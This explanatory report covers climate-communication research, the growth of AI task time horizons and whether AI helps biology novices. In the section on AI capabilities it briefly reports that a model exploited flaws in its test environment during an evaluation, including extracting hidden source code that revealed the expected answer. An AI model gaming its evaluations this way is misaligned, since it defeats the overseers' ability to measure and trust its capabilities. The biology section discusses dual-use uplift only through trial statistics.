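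Participants did significantly better on the direct questions. Sterner and colleagues concluded that participants knew how accumulation works but didn't recognise when to apply it. They were volunteers interested in sustainability, and most had a degree, so the general public might do worse.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports a similar result from 277 people aged 18 to 75. About 80% solved stock-and-flow problems correctly when the problems used only words, whatever the subject matter.

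This is a good objection to the claim that educated adults can't understand accumulation. It is less reassuring for communicators, because climate news resembles the hard task more than the easy one. Newspaper readers see a graph of emissions without being asked to compare them with uptake. Communicators could supply that comparison by saying that people emit about twice as much CO2 as the land and oceans absorb. It might also help to say how long CO2 lasts. Sterner and colleagues cite a study by Dryden and colleagues in which people thought CO2 left the air within decades of being emitted, but each tonne raises the concentration for thousands of years.

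A longer exercise may help too. In the World Climate simulation, participants play negotiators who agree on emissions and then see the consequences in a computer model. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* found that participants' understanding of accumulation improved substantially. However, few members of the public will spend hours in a simulation like this.

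The error would matter for policy if it made delay look harmless. In an earlier paper, Sterman and Booth Sweeney noted that many Americans wanted to wait for more evidence of harm before acting, and argued that waiting guarantees further warming because CO2 accumulates. They are right about the warming, but that doesn't show that people want to wait because they misunderstand accumulation. Sterner and colleagues point out that earlier studies of the error had not tested whether people who make it are less supportive of climate policy.

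### Getting used to slow change

People also adapt to gradual warming, which is often called the "boiling frog" effect after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. Liu, Snell and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect how much temperatures had risen over five years. Their sense of the risk depended more on their politics and personal beliefs than on the actual change. The global average rises by only about 0.14 °C in five years, far less than the usual difference between one day and the next, so people could not be expected to notice it without records.

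In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested whether the choice of record affects how people perceive climate change's impact. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each winter. They generated the graphs in pairs that were equally correlated with time, with correlations from 0.1 (almost no visible trend) to 0.7 (a clear trend). Participants then rated three things from 1 to 10.

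A second experiment, with 247 participants, used records from five real lakes. The table gives the average ratings and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Rating | Temperature graph | Freezing graph | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town: effect of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.40 |
| Fictional town: change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.32 |
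| Fictional town: change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| Real lakes: effect of climate change | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.49 |
| Real lakes: change in temperature | 6.6 | 8.0 | 0.70 |
| Real lakes: change in how often the lake freezes | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.82 |

Oddly, people who saw no temperature data thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw 80 years of it. The effect on perceived impact also appeared in repeat experiments, including one that added a trend line to the temperature graph. The larger differences for the real lakes deserve some caution because Liu and colleagues picked the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, not in temperature, which probably favoured the freezing graph.

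### Why the frozen lake seems to change more

Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. Suppose the chance that a lake freezes falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 80 years. On average, it will freeze 16 times in the first 20 years, then 12, 8 and 4 times in the next three 20-year periods. The graph will still start with a nearly solid row of frozen winters and end with a nearly solid row of unfrozen ones, so readers are tempted to look for the year when everything changed.

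They tested this with 398 more people, using data that contained no sudden shift. With the freezing graph, 73% said they saw a shift, compared with 56% for the temperature graph, and their answers about when it had happened were more consistent. A statistical model for detecting abrupt changes produced the same error. It could treat a slow rise in temperature as ordinary variation between winters, but for the freezing data it had no separate measure of variation to absorb the trend, so it tended to detect a change in the odds of freezing.

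The illusion probably explains only part of the effect. Ratings of climate impact in this experiment averaged about 0.7 points higher with the freezing graph. People who saw a sudden shift gave ratings 0.7 to 1 point higher than people who didn't, but the freezing graph raised the share who saw one by only 17 percentage points, which accounts for less than 0.2 of the 0.7 points. A single question about sudden shifts is a crude measure, so the true share could be larger. But some of the difference may arise because losing a skating season is easier to picture than a warmer average. When Liu and colleagues relabelled the freezing graph "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F", the plainer labels reduced the perceived impact if the trend was unclear, but made little difference if it was obvious.

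### Does the lake graph inform or exaggerate?

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both graphs represent the same warming, and freezing is a real threshold for people who skate or fish on a lake. Readers of a temperature graph have to work out for themselves what another degree means for the ice.

However, the experiment can't show that the freezing graph made people better informed. A rating of how much climate change has affected a town has no correct value, so 7.5 may be no more accurate than 6.6. The question about sudden shifts did have a correct answer, and the freezing graph led more people to get it wrong.

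The result also depends on the threshold. If a lake froze in every winter that averaged below 29 °F, warming from 10 °F to 25 °F would not show up on the graph. A communicator who chose the threshold after looking at the data could make the same warming look dramatic or invisible.

Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible, and suggest that future research test the combination. Showing both seems the right default, because the temperature graph corrects the impression of a sudden shift and the freezing graph shows why the trend matters. Participants spent about two minutes on the task, so whether the stronger impression lasts or affects behavior is also unknown.

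### How scientists report the rate of warming

Many climate announcements are about records. The WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase "off the charts"* (2026) gives the level of warming for January to September, about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial average, and its first key message is that 2026 will be one of the four warmest years on record. A ranking is little guide to the rate of warming, because the planet would keep setting records whether it warmed by 0.1 °C or 0.3 °C a decade.

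Forster and colleagues give the level and rate of human-induced warming in the same sentence. This measure excludes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They give a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C for the level in 2025 and 0.2 to 0.4 °C per decade for the rate.

Communicators can show acceleration by comparing the current rate of warming with past rates, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put human-induced warming at 0.2 °C per decade for 2010–2019. Forster and colleagues recalculated that figure with current data and methods and got 0.26 °C, so most of the apparent increase to the latest rate of 0.27 °C comes from the updated data and methods. Observed temperatures, which include natural fluctuations, seem to show a slowdown, from 0.37 to 0.30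 °C per decade.

The University of Leeds announced these findings in *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. The title is fair as a comparison with the 2000s. Human-induced warming has sped up since then, mainly because the air contains less pollution that reflects sunlight. But the estimated rate of warming was the same as in the previous year's update.

Sea level is a clearer example. Pan (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, a Chinese news report on the WMO's findings, writes that it rose 2.4 millimetres a year in 1993–2002 and 3.9 in 2017–2026. Both periods last ten years, and the difference is large enough to see without arithmetic.

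### Naming the date

The University of Leeds also told readers that warming would pass 1.5 °C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris climate agreement, in "about four years". Dividing the remaining 0.13 °C by the warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade gives 4.8 years from 2025, or around 2030. Using the ends of the likely range for the rate gives about 3 or 6.5 years. Uncertainty about the level of warming matters even more, because its likely range already includes 1.5 °C.

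A date also needs a definition of what counts as crossing the limit. The Paris limits refer to the long term, and El Niño can push a single year above the long-term trend. Pan reports that the European Union's Copernicus climate service put the chance of 2026 as a whole exceeding 1.5 °C above 99%, which would make it the second calendar year to do so, after 2024. Readers who know this could reasonably be confused by a forecast that the world will pass the limit in 2030. Anyone who names a date should therefore say in the same sentence that it refers to the long-term trend.

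Communicators can also express the remaining carbon budget, the amount of CO2 people can still emit before warming reaches a limit, as a number of years. Forster and colleagues estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit 130 billion tonnes and have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. That is a little over three years of emissions at the current rate. For an 83% chance the budget is 30 billion tonnes, less than a year's emissions, and for a 17% chance it is 340 billion, about eight years' worth. A budget may help people distinguish stocks from flows, because it visibly shrinks even when emissions are steady.

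But that is a guess. Forster and colleagues measured the climate, not readers' responses, so their work offers no evidence that adding a rate, a date or a budget improves understanding or raises concern. The stock-and-flow tasks and the lake experiments don't settle this either, because they didn't compare these ways of describing warming. Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio propose in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows* (2019) that people judge the same data differently when they see totals instead of changes, which is a reason to test the wording before relying on it.

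The epidemic experiments are a poor substitute for such a test. Schonger and Sele's students did better when they estimated the time to a threshold, but much of the advantage came from avoiding repeated multiplication. At a steady 0.27 °C per decade, working out the temperature in 2035 is about as easy as working out when warming reaches 1.5 °C. Naming 2030 might still raise concern by making the problem feel closer, but the Swiss experiment did not measure concern.

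## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and will the trend last?

The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. In February 2026, three researchers argued that growth was already levelling off, but the simplest version of their forecast has since failed. Growth has to slow eventually, but the measurements so far can't show when, and they mostly cover work that a computer can check.

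### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a program that checks the result. The set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks.

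METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 1 hour and 4 hours average out at 2 hours. The AI model attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans, and METR fits a curve to the decline. If p is the model's chance of success and t the human time in minutes,

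ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential pattern comes from the data.

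Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

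The formula also shows that whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially depends on how they are measured. The ratio α/β is the logarithm of the horizon, so when the horizon grows exponentially, the same models improve only linearly as measured by α/β.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models released since 2023. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the reported doubling time is 3.6 months.

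A quantity that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) in a year. The three estimates imply annual growth factors of about 3.3, 7 and 10. After two years, a five-hour horizon would reach 54 hours at the slowest rate and about 500 hours (roughly three months of full-time work) at the fastest.

The three estimates don't establish a steady acceleration, because they cover different periods and different tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 165 days since 2023. The new tasks reduced the second figure to 131 days and left the first almost unchanged. The January estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which includes 3.6 months (about 110 days). For models released since 2024, METR had already estimated 89 days in January, which is shorter than the November figure. Progress since 2023 has probably been faster than before, but these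 numbers don't show that it sped up again during 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also thought an acceleration was possible but that it was too early to tell.

The estimates for individual models are much less precise than the trend.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
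| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. Cotra is a METR researcher whose forecast for 2026 had already begun to look too low.

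### What the benchmark measures badly

The intervals widen because METR has few tasks that are hard for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates too.

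The results also depend on which tasks METR includes. When it changed the set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones make the trend steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR considers the new set better, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

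Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. A future jump or stall in the horizon could therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

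Some models cheat on the tests, so their scores depend on how METR treats those runs. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited flaws in the test environment during a June 2026 evaluation, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

A more basic limitation is that the tasks are tidier than most work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually than for software. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, and a constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time, just as constant undercounting doesn't change the slope of an epidemic curve on a logarithmic axis. None of METR's software tasks measures whether a novice does better in a biology laboratory with AI help, so the doubling time doesn't measure growth in biological uplift.

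Progress may be slower where success depends on judgement. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this is harder when nobody will know for months whether a decision was right. METR's November update included some such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

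*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. It compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

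If that gap were constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings of 3.6 months each. Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would mean the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than the benchmark horizon. His comparison uses extrapolated horizons, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

### The case for an S-curve

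Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data may be the first part of an S-shaped curve. They took the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025 and fitted

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling that h approaches. The curve gets steeper until its inflection point and flatter afterwards. In the best fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

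This is a strong claim, because a curve of this kind is exactly halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 and Grok 4, the leading models just before and after that date, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The claim therefore implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, an estimate ten times too high for a model with a 4-minute horizon is a smaller error than one 25% too high for a model with a 173-minute horizon. The S-curve's low average error therefore depends almost entirely on how well it fits the last few models, and the curve could be badly wrong about the first five years without raising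 that average much. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways isn't fair.

They also offer a more interesting explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits the horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability gained by training larger models on more data, and r is the ability gained by training them to reason through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. Because the two are multiplied, rapid growth in r can keep total growth looking exponential after b begins to flatten. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

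Ge and colleagues present all this as a plausible alternative and say continued exponential growth is also plausible. A later version has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still write in the abstract that they aren't trying to establish a rigorous forecast.

### How the forecast has held up

The single S-curve failed almost at once. It implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That result alone was weak evidence, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Then, on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page, and even the bottom of that model's interval was 5.3 hours, or about 320 minutes.

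METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. If the ceiling were raised by 55%, the same increase as in GPT-5's estimate, it would be about 310 minutes, still slightly below the interval. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten too soon. The S-curve forecast comes first, before solar power and falling birth rates.

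The two-part version is harder to reject because it predicted rapid growth until the middle of 2026. However, it still limits how far the horizon can grow. At the inflection point in June 2026, r is at half its maximum, so further gains in reasoning can at most double the horizon. The other part, b, is more than halfway to its maximum, so it can contribute less than another doubling. Under this model, the horizon can therefore never reach four times its June 2026 value. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass that limit in January 2027.

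Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update. This counts against a sharp slowdown in the summer, but five months is too short to rule out a gradual one.

### Why early data can't settle the question

Well before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Let E be the value that exponential growth would reach and K the ceiling. The S-curve that starts out on the same path has the value

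h = E / (1 + E/K)

which means that h falls short of E by the fraction h/K. A model at 10% of the ceiling is only 10% below the exponential, and the shortfall doesn't reach a factor of two until the model is halfway to the ceiling. METR's note puts the usual error for a single model at about a factor of two in each direction. One measurement therefore can't reveal the slowdown until about the inflection point, although a run of several models might reveal it earlier.

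Suppose the horizon starts at about one hour and at first doubles every four months.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

Someone who saw only the first year couldn't tell which of these futures to expect, even though they differ by a factor of six after three years.

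METR argues against fitting an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one Ge and colleagues' curve implies, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

The same difficulty applies to claims that growth is faster than exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four curves, one of which levels off, fit METR's data equally well. If the trend is exponential, the analysis projects that models will reach a horizon of 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033. If growth is faster than exponential, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. Each range assumes that its curve is correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

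### What would help, and what each side should say

When the data don't show whether growth will continue, forecasters need another reason to expect it to continue or stop. For those who have none, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests assuming that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is T / (T + s). Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives T = 7 and a 22% chance that growth changes course within two years. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. The faster pace since 2024 was only about two years old when the essay appeared, so the same rule gives a 50% chance that this trend changes within two years.

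One possible driver of progress is that AI now speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is the best direct evidence against an imminent plateau, but outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

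People who expect exponential growth to continue should state the measured trend separately from the projection. They could say that time horizons on METR's software tasks doubled about every 4.3 months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months, and that another year at that pace would multiply them by 5 to 11. The figure for another year is a conditional projection, like Vallance's chart, and needs the same warning that the pace may change.

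People who expect an S-curve should name a ceiling and a date so that their forecast can be tested. "All exponentials end" is true, but no measurement could disprove it, because it is compatible with a ceiling of three hours or three hundred years. Ge and colleagues' first curve was specific enough to test, and the next model's result showed it was wrong.

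## How much does AI help novices in biology so far?

In the largest laboratory trial to date, biology novices with AI completed the main set of tasks about as often as novices who had only the internet. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A second study found a much larger gain on biology problems solved at a computer. Both studies appeared in February 2026 and tested AI models from around mid-2025. By December 2026 those models were well behind the best available, and no newer laboratory trial with novices appears to have reported results.

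These studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources alone, usually the internet. Governments and AI companies want to know the uplift in biology because people can use many laboratory skills for either medicine or weapons. Benchmark scores had given them reason to worry. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts write such questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

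### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with four-hour sessions five days a week. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory skills.

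The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block some biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. For most of the trial, the newest models were those available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

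Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, which was completing the three central tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

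Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant evidence that AI increased success (P = 0.759). This P value does not mean there is a 76% probability that AI had no effect.

The whole trial had only nine successes, so two or three people doing slightly better or worse could have changed which group came out ahead, and chance could easily have hidden a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the expected number of successes per group from about five to nine or ten, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

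Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters also expected higher rates than either group achieved. The tasks were much harder for novices than the pilot tests had suggested.

The trial measured how many novices succeeded with AI more precisely than how much AI helped them. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so most novices like these could not complete the three tasks in eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025. But the comparison between the groups is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

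Even the people who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks.

### Pooled results and partial progress

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability, and it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. Combining the tasks makes the estimate more precise because each person contributes several results instead of one.

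| Estimate | Success rate with AI divided by rate without | 95% interval | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | Yes |
| Central tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 | No |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 | No |

The claim that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed comes from the last row. Its interval is a credible interval, so if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within it. Suppose 20% of novices can complete some task using only the internet. A ratio of 1.42 would raise that to 28%, while the ends of the interval would give 15% and 52%. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

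This is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but it is weaker than a result from a planned analysis would have been, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that favours a particular answer. Hong and colleagues reduced that risk by trying several versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks before stopping. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the rest. Using a model designed for ordered steps, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending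 on the task.

The two groups differed most clearly on the central task that most people completed. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks, so a single low P value could be due to chance.

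*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means tripling the odds of success, since the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that size, but it would be too strong if doubling the odds also counts as large.

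### The gain on computer-based tasks

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compared them on eight sets of problems, some of which gave people up to 13 hours. Participants did no laboratory work. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as in the laboratory trial, but only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released halfway through the study.

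Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that both groups attempted. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may not show the best they could do.

Few people took part. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI by a fixed rule. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. The researchers assigned them at random, and each typically did only one task.

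Alternating compares people with themselves, so a person's general ability can't explain the difference. But the many answers came from only ten people, who may not be typical of novices. They also knew when they had AI, which might have affected how hard they tried. A few participants found questions from two of the sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early.

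A multiple also doesn't show how well people did in absolute terms. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, gives the accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (The ratio of those percentages is 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 is presumably an adjusted estimate.) Novices improved a great deal with AI but still got about five in six answers wrong.

The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the novices were not using the models as well as they could. On many questions, a novice would probably have done better by copying a good model's answer than by working on the question with the model.

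### Why both results can be right

Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as the knowledge AI supplies, but this usual explanation can't account for the whole difference between the two results. Suppose completing a task requires getting both a knowledge part and a practical part right. If AI made people four times as likely to get the knowledge part right and changed nothing else, they would be four times as likely to complete the task. The interval for the trial's main outcome ends at 2.62, so the gain from knowledge must have been smaller in the laboratory than on the computer-based tasks.

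One likely reason is that the internet group in the laboratory had more opportunity to catch up, with eight weeks, instructional videos and unlimited attempts. Zhang and colleagues' control group got only about one answer in twenty right, so a large multiple was possible. A group that is already right more than a quarter of the time can't improve fourfold.

Suppose 60% of people with the internet and 90% of people with AI eventually work out what to do, and 15% of those who do, in either group, can then carry it out. The overall success rates are 9% and 13.5%, a 1.5-fold gain. In groups the size of those in the trial, about seven people would succeed with the internet and ten with AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

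AI can also supply the whole answer to a written question, but a novice in a laboratory has to describe what is happening, judge the reply and act on it. The trial's participants often found that difficult. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used AI more did no better on the task Hong and colleagues examined. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some skills more easily by watching.

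Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### How often the AI was wrong

Some of what looked like a lack of practical skill resulted from bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the trial's records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings for one of the central tasks, which began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer.

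Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group started this task, and 12 eventually succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 people who had made the wrong choice by their final attempt, and 4 more who had chosen correctly but used an unsuitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as making the right initial choice, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle, since only about a fifth of those 56 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several options, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

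That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the practical stage. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better.

If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded at this task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%.

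The reanalysis is good evidence that one obstacle has shrunk since 2025, but much weaker evidence that a new trial would find a large effect. The main outcome required success on three tasks, and better advice on one doesn't remove the difficulties of the other two. Uplift also depends on how well the internet group does, so counting the AI group's mistakes can't measure it. And a model that gives the right answer when researchers test it may still fail to help a novice who leaves out an important detail or doesn't follow the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues cautiously conclude that future studies "could find greater uplift".

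Other tests from 2026 suggest that AI's judgement about laboratory work is still limited. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents 20 sets of records from real research projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they often had the knowledge they needed but did not apply it. Each agent tried each task only once. None of the tasks involved a novice, and all were decisions for professional researchers, which may be harder than helping a beginner.

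Benchmarks may also miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that are common when novices work in a laboratory. OpenAI argues that existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out these parts of ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data instead.

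### What developers say about the risk

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone could finish an eight-week trial of it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

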